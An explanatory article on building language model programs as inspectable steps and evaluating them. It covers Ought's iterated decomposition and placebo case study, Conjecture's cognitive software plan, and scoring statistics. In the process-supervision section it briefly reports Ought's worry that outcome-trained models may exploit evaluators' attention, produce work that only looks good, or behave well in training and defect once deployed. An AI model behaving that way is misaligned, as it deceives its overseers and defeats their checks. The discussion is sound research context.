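# Turning language model calls into inspectable steps by reading execution traces

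## Language model programs, traces and white-box steps

A language model program carries out a task by combining ordinary code with one or more calls to a language model. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and a model call sends it some text and gets text back. The simplest such program makes one end-to-end call, which receives the whole task and returns the final answer. It is quick to write and often good enough. When it fails, the developer has the input and the wrong answer, but very little information about how the model got from one to the other.

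The usual remedy is to divide the task into parts that a person can check one at a time, record what each part did on real cases, and fix the parts that go wrong. Engineers built language software as multi-step pipelines long before chatbots. They can now choose instead to have a single language model call attempt the whole job.

### One refund, one call, three steps

Suppose a shop refunds any order if the customer asks within 30 days of ordering. On 4 April a customer writes that she ordered a kettle on 3 March, that it arrived on 7 March, and that she wants her money back. She ordered it 32 days ago, so the shop should refuse the refund. The shop's program passes the email and the rule to a model in one end-to-end call, and the model returns "refund approved".

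The model may have picked the wrong date, miscounted the days or misread the rule, and we can't tell which from the answer. This is an opaque call, meaning that the model does several pieces of reasoning at once, so nobody can check them separately.

The developer therefore tries a decomposition, which divides the task into steps and specifies how their outputs combine. A step is a unit of the program with its own input and output, and it can be a model call, a function or a tool use. Here is what the new program does with the same email.

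| Step | Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order date | Narrower call | The email | 7 March |
| Apply the 30-day rule | Code step | 7 March and 4 April | 28 days, approve |
| Write the reply | Narrower call | "Approve" and the customer's name | A letter promising a refund |

A narrower call is a model call limited to one sub-question and given only the context it needs. A code step is ordinary deterministic code that doesn't call a model. The table is a small trace, the record of one run, which lists every step in order with its inputs, outputs and settings. A real trace would also include details such as the model's name and version. Each row is a span, the record of one step. In practice, a span also links to the step that called it.

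The new program also got this customer's case wrong, but the developer can now see that the first step returned the delivery date instead of the order date and that the arithmetic after it was correct. The shop's emails carry an order number in the subject line, so she drops the first model call and has the code look up the order date in the shop's database. The database is a tool, meaning an external system, such as a search engine, database or solver, that either the program calls or the model chooses to call. She keeps the call that writes the letter, which is a residual model call, meaning one that remains after the developer has moved everything that code can do into code.

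Each part of the repaired program is a white-box step, meaning a person can read and check its input, its output and its rule or narrow purpose without looking at the other parts.

### The loop

The kettle example alone proves little, so the developer needs a few hundred emails with a gold standard, the answers people have prepared for scoring the program. She sets some of these emails aside as a held-out test set, which she does not look at while changing the program. Otherwise, she may end up with a program that fits only the emails she has read.

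The procedure that follows has a published form. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, set it out in five steps:

1. Start with a minimal decomposition.
2. Run it on inputs that have gold-standard answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a model.
4. Inspect the traces of the failures to find the step at fault.
5. Change that step, by splitting it further, supplying other context or editing the prompt.

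The developer then returns to the second step, and stops when the program performs well enough or the time and money run out. The minimal decomposition described here first finds the relevant section of a paper and then answers from it, but a single end-to-end call is an equally good starting point.

Two techniques make the fourth step less of a guess. In oracle substitution, the developer replaces one step's output with the known correct output and measures how much the final result improves. Suppose the three-step refund program gets 70 of 100 emails right, and 95 when she types in the true order dates. A perfect date step would then add 25 points, so she knows to work on that step. Replay means running a recorded case again from a chosen step, with the earlier steps held fixed. She can then try a new prompt for the letter without paying for the earlier calls again or wondering whether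 their outputs changed.

### Ought and the supervision of process

Reppert and colleagues worked at Ought, a non-profit research organisation that built Elicit, an assistant for searching and reading scientific papers. They named the loop "iterated decomposition" and tried it on three tasks, including identifying placebos in clinical trials. It grew out of an older idea of Ought's called factored cognition, which means breaking difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent tasks. Ought first studied this with human participants and moved to language models once the models could do the small tasks.

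It is an open question whether all reasoning divides this neatly. *AGISF Week 4*, a 2023 course summary on the subject, describes the 1999 online chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. Better judgement at each move apparently mattered more than the number of players.

Ought cared about decomposition for the sake of what it called process supervision, as well as accuracy. Process supervision means training and using language models in ways that rely on intermediate steps a person can understand, so that people check the reasoning as well as the outcome. Reppert and colleagues use "supervision" in a modest sense, to mean that the developer checks the output or behaviour of single steps and always has the correct answer available.

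Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places systems on a line between process and outcome. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of trust in process, because engineers had no record of earlier launches to go by and expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules, is at the outcome end. It has separate networks for representing the position, predicting the next state, and estimating value and choosing moves. Training tuned all three together to win, so they may not represent anything a person would recognise, and naming their jobs doesn't make them inspectable.

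The refund loop falls in the middle of this line because a person reads the steps, but changes are kept or rejected based on their score on the gold standard.

Ought's case against scoring outcomes alone starts from tasks where nobody can see the outcome in time, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over several decades. A trainer who cannot wait that long has to reward forecasts that look good, and Ought feared that these may not be the ones that are good. A model trained this way may produce work that looks systematic but is worse in exactly the places that are hard to measure. It may also learn to exploit gaps in its evaluators' attention. Reppert and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, a model could behave well throughout training and defect once in use.

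They concede that outcome feedback works well for basic question answering, summaries and simple code, where people can easily tell good output from bad. The refund program falls into this category, and so, more or less, do Ought's own test tasks, which all had known answers. Those tests could show whether stepwise programs score higher, but not that they are harder to corrupt.

In early 2023, Reppert and colleagues believed that process supervision was ahead because models were weak and complex tasks needed several calls. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless infrastructure for stepwise work improved. This would follow the pattern of computer vision and language processing, which both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. Ought had also described how this happens. A team starts with meaningful components, tracks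 one overall metric, and then trains all the components together to raise it, which improves the metric but leaves the components without meaning on their own.

Ought hoped that a stepwise system might preserve its own structure by including an evaluator that rejects any change that would blur a component's role, though it admitted that this would work only under narrow conditions. One reader asked why anyone maintaining such a system would install the evaluator when they would gain more from training end to end. He thought cost was more likely to keep components separate, since one general vision network can serve many different robots. Another reader suggested that thousands of lines of hand-built modules may be harder to predict than a system optimised for one known goal. This second objection seems more serious for anyone building these programs, since a program split into eighty steps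 can be as hard to understand as a single call.

"Process" can itself mean several things, and Reppert and colleagues name four ways in which it varies:

- **Causality:** how the steps connect to the answer. A model may write out its reasoning and then answer on other grounds. If a second call receives only that reasoning, and nothing else from which it could solve the task, the reasoning must have played a part.
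- **Content:** what the steps do, such as bringing in more of a long document, searching the web or applying several criteria to one question.
- **Designer:** who decides how the steps fit together. This may be the developer, the user, the model, or a mixture in which the developer supplies a menu and the model picks from it.
- **Purpose:** what the decomposition is for. It may aim at a higher score, at a model of how one ought to reason, or at work that is easier to supervise.

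The last of these can involve conflicting aims. An extra step that lets a clerk check the order date costs money and may not improve the score. Ought's programs were mostly written by human developers, with the model making occasional choices. They improved accuracy mostly by helping the model handle long papers. In online comments, Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive and a co-author of the 2023 paper, set a stricter aim, that the reasoning be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. To enforce completeness and causal responsibility, Ought withheld the larger context from the individual steps.

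### Conjecture's cognitive software

Conjecture, an AI company, developed a related programme because it worried about powerful systems that nobody understands. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which lists Ought among groups with similar ideas, uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. Conjecture says developers should use as little Magic as they can and keep track of where it remains. It compares this to the programming language Rust, where programmers must use the word "unsafe" to mark any code that escapes the usual memory checks.

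*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) sets out a fuller plan. It defines cognitive software roughly as whatever one could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to carry out. Leahy and Alfour want developers to build, test and maintain it as they would other software. They argue that an engineer can test each small part of even a terrible codebase in isolation, but that nobody can do this with the parts of a neural network.

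The second phase, which follows work on basic infrastructure, concerns CTAC, a programming language with model calls built in. Two of the keywords its designers imagine would operate on traces. The "reflect" keyword would make the system review its own recent trace and write notes on it. The "reify" keyword would make it go through a trace and distil it into a "tactic", a small reusable program. The designers also want a construct that inspects the recent trace and halts the run until a person has looked. In late 2024 they called CTAC an early proof of concept.

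The third phase concerns how a collection of such small programs can grow without becoming disorganized. Leahy and Alfour base this phase on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short JavaScript "skills" and reusing old skills in new ones. People can read what Voyager learned because it is code, and they can intervene before the code runs, while it runs, or afterwards using the trace. But the skill library got messier over time. Early skills had sensible names like "craftChest", while later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour conclude that readable code is only a start, and propose stricter type systems, better debuggers and measures of code complexity to keep it organized.

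Some abilities are hard to write as code, such as a writing style or a judgement that has to be fast. In the fourth phase, Conjecture would teach these to the model one piece at a time and check after each how the new knowledge generalises. The most speculative version of this phase is an "empty language model" that learns patterns first and facts later, which Conjecture could not afford to build. The fifth phase would combine everything into programs that solve problems the way people do. Leahy and Alfour claim internal progress on these later phases but give no measurements.

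Readers objected most strongly to the order of work. One argued that making modest systems legible is easy and may teach us nothing about the very capable, dangerous ones, so the plan left the hard part for last. Leahy answered that he did not expect to solve the hard problems of alignment this way. He wanted to avoid running into them by accident, because developers who understand what they are building can decline to build what they cannot vouch for. The same reader disputed the claim that whatever makes AI useful also makes it safe, since developers often give up legibility to gain capability. Leahy called that a political choice and a matter for governance. The reader thought this was a bad place to rely on governance, because the boundary is so blurry and the incentive to cross it is so large. That still looks like the strongest point in the exchange. Others feared that a less careful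 competitor would get there first, and Leahy agreed that his plan needs political limits on such competitors.

He admitted that no theory predicts which problems ordinary code can solve and which need a neural network, so his working rule is to use as much code as possible and put bounds on the neural parts.

### Degrees of openness

A trace records every step in much the same format, so it is easy to overestimate how much of a program can be inspected. The refund examples contain three quite different cases.

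The 30-day rule is readable code, so anyone who can subtract dates can work out what it will do with a future email.

The call that looked for the order date is narrower, and its input and output are visible. A clerk can compare the email with the answer in a few seconds and catch the mistake. But there is no rule to read, so each check covers only one email, and the call may fail in a new way on the next.

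The original end-to-end call remains opaque even with logging switched on. The developer can see the full prompt, the answer and any reasoning the model wrote out, but cannot test the model's choice of date separately from its counting of days, so the call is still not a white-box step.

Splitting a task into steps and tracing them doesn't reveal how the network inside the model works. The network that picked 7 March is the same one that approved the refund in a single call. Interpretability research studies the network's inner workings, and Ought regarded decomposition as a complement to it, because the better people are at dividing up a task, the less depends on understanding what happens inside each call.

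## One full pass through the loop: finding placebos in clinical trials

Ought applied the loop to real clinical trial papers, and Reppert and colleagues reported what went wrong as well as the scores. A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to groups, called arms, that receive different treatments. A placebo is a substance or procedure that researchers give the control arm to mimic the treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants can't tell which arm they are in. Given the text of a paper, the program must determine whether the trial used a placebo (classification) and, if so, what it was (description).

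People who review medical research with Elicit need both answers, because a comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than a comparison with no treatment. Ought also picked the task because it was fairly easy. The team wanted to try decomposition where it was likely to succeed and see what still failed.

Most papers on placebo trials mention the placebo outright, but searching for the word isn't enough. One paper in the set describes a trial whose control patients were on a waiting list, and lists the lack of an "attention-placebo" condition as a limitation. Other papers never mention a placebo, so the reader has to work out from the procedure whether the trial used one. Some papers give the placebo's contents in one sentence, while others spread the details over several paragraphs.

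Two paid workers on Surge, a data-labelling platform, each wrote an answer for the gold standard. A trusted Ought worker then decided the final version, usually making substantial changes. Ought also corrected mistakes in the gold standard when it noticed them during scoring. Ought scored each trial separately because one paper may report both a blinded trial and an open one. The published scores cover 48 trials for classification and 20 for description. The appendix counts 61 trials in 47 papers, and Reppert and colleagues don't explain the difference.

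### The baseline and its failures

The baseline was the method Elicit already used to answer questions about papers. A ranking model called monoT5 sorted the paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question. The program then passed only the top paragraph to text-davinci-002, a 2022 language model. The prompt instructed the model to answer in one phrase or sentence, or to reply that the excerpt didn't mention the answer.

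This baseline program classified 71% of the trials correctly and described 25% of the placebos correctly. All 14 trials it misclassified had a placebo. Only trials with a placebo count towards the description score, so it seems that 20 of the 48 trials had one and the program found 6 of them. A program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58% on classification.

The developers looked at what each step had done in the 14 failures and found that the ranker had always missed the part of the paper that most clearly stated there was a placebo. In 10 trials, the paragraph it chose contained no evidence of one. In the other 4, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and text-davinci-002 failed to conclude that the trial had used one.

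In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis, for example, the ranker chose a passage about secondary outcomes that mentions "the placebo group" but doesn't describe the placebo. The description is elsewhere in the paper. Treated patients received vitamin C in a 5% dextrose solution, and the others received the solution alone. In a study of oxytocin nasal spray, the ranker also chose a passing reference to a "placebo-controlled" approach and missed the sentence describing the placebo, a spray with every ingredient except oxytocin.

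A developer who saw only the wrong answers might have spent days rewording the answering prompt. That would have corrected the answers for at most the 4 trials with a partial mention, because in the other 10 the paragraph contained nothing to find.

The description errors had largely the same source. The baseline failed to describe 15 placebos, and 14 of these were in the trials it had misclassified, for which it produced no description. Forcing it to produce one would not have helped, because the ranker had also missed the text needed to describe those placebos.

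This diagnosis seems to describe trials from the held-out test set, because 14 errors in 48 trials gives the same 71% accuracy that the baseline scored there. Reppert and colleagues say they drew the ideas for the next version from papers in a separate validation set, but they don't say whether they had already studied the test failures by then. That makes the later scores slightly less reliable as a held-out test.

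### Two routes to the same answer

Stuhlmüller, who ran this case, built a new decomposition that copied how the team found the answer when reading. The team had noticed that almost every paper describes its trial arms clearly and that a placebo arm is usually easy to recognise. They had also seen that many paragraphs are relevant to the question and sometimes contradict one another. The new program had one branch that examined the arms and another that checked every paragraph, and code then combined the two answers.

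The appendix contains a simplified trace for one paper, *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (2018), by Keenan, Bailey and colleagues. Their trial randomised 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either an antibiotic or a placebo twice a year for their young children.

To find the arms, the program first ranks the paragraphs by showing the model two at a time and asking which better answers the question. The model picks paragraph 12, which describes the random assignment, over paragraph 7, which gives background on earlier antibiotic campaigns. The program repeats these comparisons until it has identified the few most relevant paragraphs, then makes another call to answer the question from those. Ought called this pair of operations "rank and answer" and used it in several places.

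| Step | Kind | Output for the azithromycin paper |
|---|---|---|
| Name the trial arms | Rank and answer | Azithromycin, placebo |
| Describe each arm | Rank and answer | The antibiotic; the same liquid without the antibiotic, in an identical bottle |
| Does any arm look like a placebo? | Narrower call | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Narrower call | Yes |
| Verdict from the arms | Code step | Unclear |
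| Did the trial use a placebo, according to this paragraph? | Narrower call for each paragraph | Yes, unclear, and so on |
| Verdict from the paragraphs | Code step | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Code step | Yes |
| Describe the placebo | Rank and answer | The liquid without the antibiotic, with the same bottle and label |

The three code steps each compute a verdict. The arms verdict is "unclear" if participants could tell the arms apart. Otherwise, it is the answer to whether an arm looks like a placebo. The paragraph verdict is "yes" if at least one paragraph indicates that there was a placebo and none indicates that there wasn't, and otherwise "no". The combined verdict is "yes" if either of these verdicts is "yes" and the other doesn't contradict it, and otherwise "no".

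A weakness of the paragraph rule is that if the model misreads a single paragraph as evidence that the trial had no placebo, that error outweighs any number of paragraphs that describe the placebo correctly.

### The idle branch

The new program classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly (98%). A gain this large over the baseline would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0004), although the test set was small.

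The developers read the traces and found that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph branch. The arms branch never confirmed a placebo. Whenever it tentatively identified a placebo arm, the output of the next call was that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and the branch then returned "unclear".

The azithromycin run contains this mistake. Keenan and colleagues kept participants from knowing which treatment they received, and the placebo looked the same as the drug, with identical bottles and labels. The program's own description of the arm mentioned the identical bottle. But the combining rule doesn't treat "unclear" as contradicting "yes", so it kept the paragraph verdict, and the final answer was right.

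This seems to be the most useful finding in the case. The arms branch contributed almost nothing, even though it looked sensible and followed the way a person would naturally reason about a trial. The 98% score would not have revealed the problem, and neither would reviewing only failed runs, since a run like this one ends with the correct answer. Developers also need to read some successful traces.

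A developer who finds an idle branch can either delete it, which saves the cost of its calls, or repair the question about whether participants could tell. Reppert and colleagues give no score for either version. They could hardly have learned from their test set whether a working arms branch helped, because only one trial was still misclassified.

For the description, the program again used rank and answer, so that the model could use several paragraphs at once. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, or 13 placebos out of 20 (p = 0.025). The program misclassified only one trial, so misclassification can explain at most one of the seven remaining failures. In the others, the program correctly detected a placebo but described it badly. Another round of the loop would have started with those descriptions.

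### Simpler programs on the same trials

Ought also ran three alternatives. The table puts them beside the baseline and the final program.

| Program | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one paragraph, chosen by monoT5 | 71% | 25% |
| One paragraph, chosen with text-davinci-002 | 65% | 10% |
| As much of the paper as fits in the prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |
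| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The first alternative kept the baseline's structure and changed the ranker. The new ranker gave a paragraph a higher score when text-davinci-002 assigned a lower probability to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". This improved results in Ought's other two case studies but not for placebos, possibly because the program still passed only one paragraph to the answering call.

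The second alternative is the closest to an end-to-end call. The program filled the prompt with the paper, asked the model to think step by step about whether the study was placebo-controlled, and then asked for a verdict and a one-sentence description. This approach did about as well as the baseline and clearly worse than the decomposition at classification (p = 0.0002). The difference in description was less certain (p = 0.06). Reppert and colleagues add that users can't easily check the answer because they can't see which part of the paper it came from.

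This was a weak version of the rival, though. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the prompt and answer combined, and the program left out whatever didn't fit. We can therefore infer little from this result about a model that can read the entire paper in one call.

The keyword rule came last, and the traces prompted it. If simply asking each paragraph about a placebo worked so well, perhaps the task didn't need a language model. The rule has three parts:

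1. If the paper contains a term such as "open-label", answer "no placebo".
2. Otherwise, if it contains a term such as "placebo", answer "placebo" and give the first matching sentence as the description.
3. If it contains neither, answer "no placebo".

This got 45 of the 48 trials right, only two fewer than a program that can make hundreds of model calls. It also did better than the prompt containing as much of the paper as would fit. But it would probably misclassify the waiting-list study, because that paper uses the word "placebo" to say there wasn't one.

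The same rule described only 2 of the 20 placebos correctly. It failed on the azithromycin paper, for example, because the first sentence containing "placebo" says only that communities received either azithromycin or placebo, not what the placebo contained. Finding the contents requires locating one or more other sentences and recognising what they describe.

So classification and description, which had looked like one task, called for different tools. A developer could reasonably use the keyword rule for classification and model calls for description, although Ought didn't report testing that combination. Reppert and colleagues also doubted that keywords would work for harder questions, such as how well participants kept to their treatment, which papers discuss in many different words.

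### Scores from 2022

The procedure still applies to newer models, but these scores come from 2022 models and are out of date. OpenAI, which made text-davinci-002, gave developers until 4 January 2024 to move their programs to a newer model.

Later systems extract far more from trial papers, and some still divide the job. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinicalTrialsHub*, split the extraction of 211 fields into eleven modules, partly to reduce invented answers. They tested 21 types of field on 100 papers, using the trials' registry entries as the gold standard. The best model, GPT-5.1, reached 0.89 for the extracted values on F1, a score that accounts for both missed and wrong answers and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.1 also judged whether differently worded answers matched, which may have favoured it slightly.

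Establishing that something is absent from a paper appears to be harder. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) compared models' judgements of 150 trial papers with experts', using a standard checklist of what such papers should report. Most models scored an F1 above 0.85 on items that a paper reported properly, but rarely above 0.40 on items that it didn't report properly or that didn't apply.

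Human review still improves accuracy. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) had independent model-driven agents extract the same values and directed reviewers to those on which the agents disagreed. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 95.2% after people had reviewed 15.6% of the values. The two branches of Ought's program also reached different verdicts on the azithromycin paper, but the combining rule resolved the disagreement without alerting anyone.

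## Starting with a single call and measuring it

The first version of a language model program should be the simplest one that might work. For most tasks, this is a single end-to-end call to the strongest model available, with all the documents a person would need to do the job. The developer scores this version before adding anything to it. If it does well enough, she can stop. Otherwise, its score is the baseline that later versions must beat. Without a baseline, she can't tell whether a new step improves the answers or only adds cost.

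A weak baseline makes every later step look more useful than it is. For example, a step that selects paragraphs helped Ought's 2022 model, which often couldn't fit a whole paper in its prompt, but it may be useless for a model that can. If the strongest model is too expensive for daily use, the developer can try cheaper ones afterwards and measure how much accuracy drops.

She should also score some crude programs, such as one that always gives the same answer. In a second case study, Reppert and colleagues asked how well the participants in each trial arm had kept to their treatment. The papers contained this information for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would presumably have scored 59%. Elicit's existing method, which they called a reasonably strong baseline, scored 53%. Their best program scored 70%, which is 17 points better than Elicit's method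 but only 11 points better than always answering "not mentioned".

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) gives a more recent example, a program that ranks rare diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. An ordinary scoring formula produces a list of 30, and a language model then reorders it. The reordering put the correct disease first 12.6 percentage points more often than the formula alone. But when Chen removed one weighting term from the formula, the formula alone got 36.3% right, against 35.3% for the full program. The model still did far better on metabolic diseases and far worse on cases from published reports, so it may be worth keeping for some patients.

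### Cases and gold answers

In their guide for practitioners, *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend collecting real user interactions, or generating synthetic ones if there are none yet. A shop that hasn't launched its refund program could have a model write emails that vary in order date, delivery date and clarity. These will probably be tidier than what customers send, so the developer should replace them with real ones when she can.

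The guide suggests annotating at least 30 cases by hand, then having an AI agent search a pool of about 100 for more cases with similar failures. This is a good way to learn what goes wrong, but the developer needs a random sample to estimate how often it goes wrong, because the agent is looking for failures.

Someone who knows the subject then writes the gold answers. Husain and Shankar favour a single expert with the final say, a "benevolent dictator". This keeps the answers consistent, but doesn't show whether another competent person would give the same ones. A second person should therefore answer some of the same cases independently.

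The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Suppose each approves 80 of 100 refunds and they agree on 90. Two people approving at random at that rate would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this: (90 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reppert and colleagues report strong agreement between their raters but give no figure.

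Disagreements often come from an unclear rule, such as whether the day of the order counts as one of the 30. The shop should clarify the rule before counting these disagreements as the program's mistakes.

Finally, the developer randomly splits the cases into a development set, which she may read as often as she likes, and a held-out test set. She should keep all the emails from one customer in the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of emails she has already read.

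### Scoring with code, people and models

Code can score any answer that has one correct form, such as a date, a number or "approve". It can also check format, count words or look for a required phrase. It does badly when many wordings are correct. Reppert and colleagues' third task was answering questions about research papers on language processing. People judged 69% of the best program's answers correct, but its score for overlap with the experts' wording was only 32%, since a reply of "true" gets nothing when the expert wrote "yes". Both measures ranked the four tested programs in the same order, so the overlap score was enough to choose between them, though it didn't show how good they were.

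A person or a model judge has to assess the letter in the refund program. A model judge is a separate model call that receives the letter and a criterion and returns a verdict. The developer has to test the judge too. People label a sample of letters as acceptable or unacceptable, and she calculates two rates. The true positive rate is the share of acceptable letters that the judge passes, and the true negative rate is the share of unacceptable letters that it fails. She needs both because, if 90% of the letters are acceptable, a judge that passes every letter agrees with people 90% of the time but catches no bad letters.

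Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these rates distort a score. Take a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. If half the letters are acceptable, it passes 45% of all letters correctly and 15% wrongly, for a score of 60%. If the program improves until 60% are acceptable, the score rises to 66%, so a gain of 10 points looks like 6. A formula from medical screening recovers the true share:

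true share = (judge's score + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Here this is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60.

The correction's accuracy depends on the two rates, which are estimated from a limited number of human labels. With 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable letters to measure this judge, the corrected score would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many letters the judge then scored. If people scored 200 random letters directly, the uncertainty would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, none of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat using the same labels for direct human scoring. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A developer therefore has to test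 the judge on her own task.

If the judge makes the same errors on two programs, it will usually still pick the better one. A judge that favours one program's style is a more serious danger. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing. If the judge prefers longer answers, a new prompt that only makes the letters longer could look like an improvement.

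Stronger judges have less of this bias, but they still have some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by swapping the order of two answers. The small Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the much more capable MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 14.7%. A majority vote of several judges helped less than one might expect, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

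Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's measured rates therefore describe its agreement with the person who labelled the cases, which may differ from its accuracy.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen on the task of extracting well-known people and things from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes graders for those criteria and compares the graders' results with the user's own grades.

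They called this "criteria drift", and it took two forms. Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. For example, two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

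The first form of drift is mostly useful, because it fills gaps in the criteria. The second can produce a false gain, because if the developer grades the baseline strictly and the new program more leniently, the score rises even if nothing has improved. Correcting gold answers while scoring, as Ought did, carries a similar risk if the corrections come from reading only one program's answers.

She can reduce the problem by grading a first batch of development cases and writing down the criteria she settles on. She can then shuffle the two programs' outputs together, hide which program produced each one, and grade them all by those criteria. If she changes the criteria later, she needs to rescore the baseline too.

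The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. But Shankar, who led the study, and Husain keep the same approach in their later guide. They tell developers to keep reviewing cases until new ones no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones.

### How many cases are enough

Ought's placebo descriptions went from 25% to 65% correct on 20 trials. Each figure estimates the program's accuracy on all such trials, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range around that estimate. If developers repeated the test many times with new trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

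The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for a score p on n cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula, and it works well with thousands of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it fails on small sets. If a program gets all 20 cases right, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. Even with 100 cases, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations.

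Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, 5 correct out of 20 gives an interval of about 11% to 47%, 13 correct gives about 43% to 82%, and 20 correct gives 84% to 100%.

The first two intervals overlap slightly, but a difference at least this large would still be unlikely if the programs were equally good. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, puts the probability at 0.025, the published p-value.

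The answers were related, though, because both programs read the same 20 trials. A paired comparison takes this into account by setting aside the cases that both programs got right or both got wrong, since these can't show which program is better, and looking only at the cases where they differ. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) names McNemar's test as the paired test for pass/fail results. Its exact form calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The published totals are consistent with the new program fixing 8 descriptions and spoiling none, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. They are also consistent with it fixing 10 and spoiling 2, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

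Pairing usually helps because the same cases tend to be hard for different programs. Miller calculates that if two programs' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing can reduce the variance of the difference by a third without extra cases.

The developer can also work out in advance how many cases she needs. Let d be the share of cases on which the programs differ and g the net gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

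n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

If the new program fixes 15% of cases and breaks 5%, then d = 0.20, g = 0.10, and n is about 155. Miller's more general formula gives about 150.

| Cases fixed | Cases spoiled | Net gain | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 234 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 469 |

If she instead tested the two programs on different sets of emails, and they scored 70% and 80%, she would need about 290 emails in each set. With 300 emails in total, she could put about 155 in the test set and use the rest for development.

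These numbers are right only if the cases are independent. She learns less from ten emails from one customer than from ten emails from ten customers. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Reppert and colleagues note that their 135 answers about treatment adherence are not independent either, so their p-value of 0.006 is somewhat too low.

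### False gains

If a developer tests enough useless changes, one can look significantly better by chance. Suppose she tests 20 new prompts on the held-out set and none is better than the old one. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the comparisons are independent, there is a 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, chance that at least one will. Keeping the highest-scoring prompt without a significance test is even riskier. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

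She should therefore try prompts on the development cases and run the test set only on the version she has chosen. If she reads the test failures and changes the program in response, those cases have become development cases and she needs new test cases.

Scores also vary between runs of the same program. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software-repair agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. In each of 12 set-ups, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one case, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens, then phrased the next thought slightly differently. One went on to search a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

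Both of those runs used temperature 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. Runs at this setting can still differ because small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic change some tokens. Lowering the temperature can also change what the developer is measuring. One agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature was lowered.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain over this noise typically takes nine runs of each program, and a 1-point gain takes 36. A single run is generally enough to detect a 10-point gain. These figures are for a test set of 500 tasks. With the same randomness per case, the typical variation of 1.5 points would become about 2.7 points on a test set of 155. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from this randomness, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty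 from having too few cases.

The variation is sometimes smaller. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its full test three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. Repeating only the judge's verdicts gave similar figures, and neither source of noise changed which model came first.

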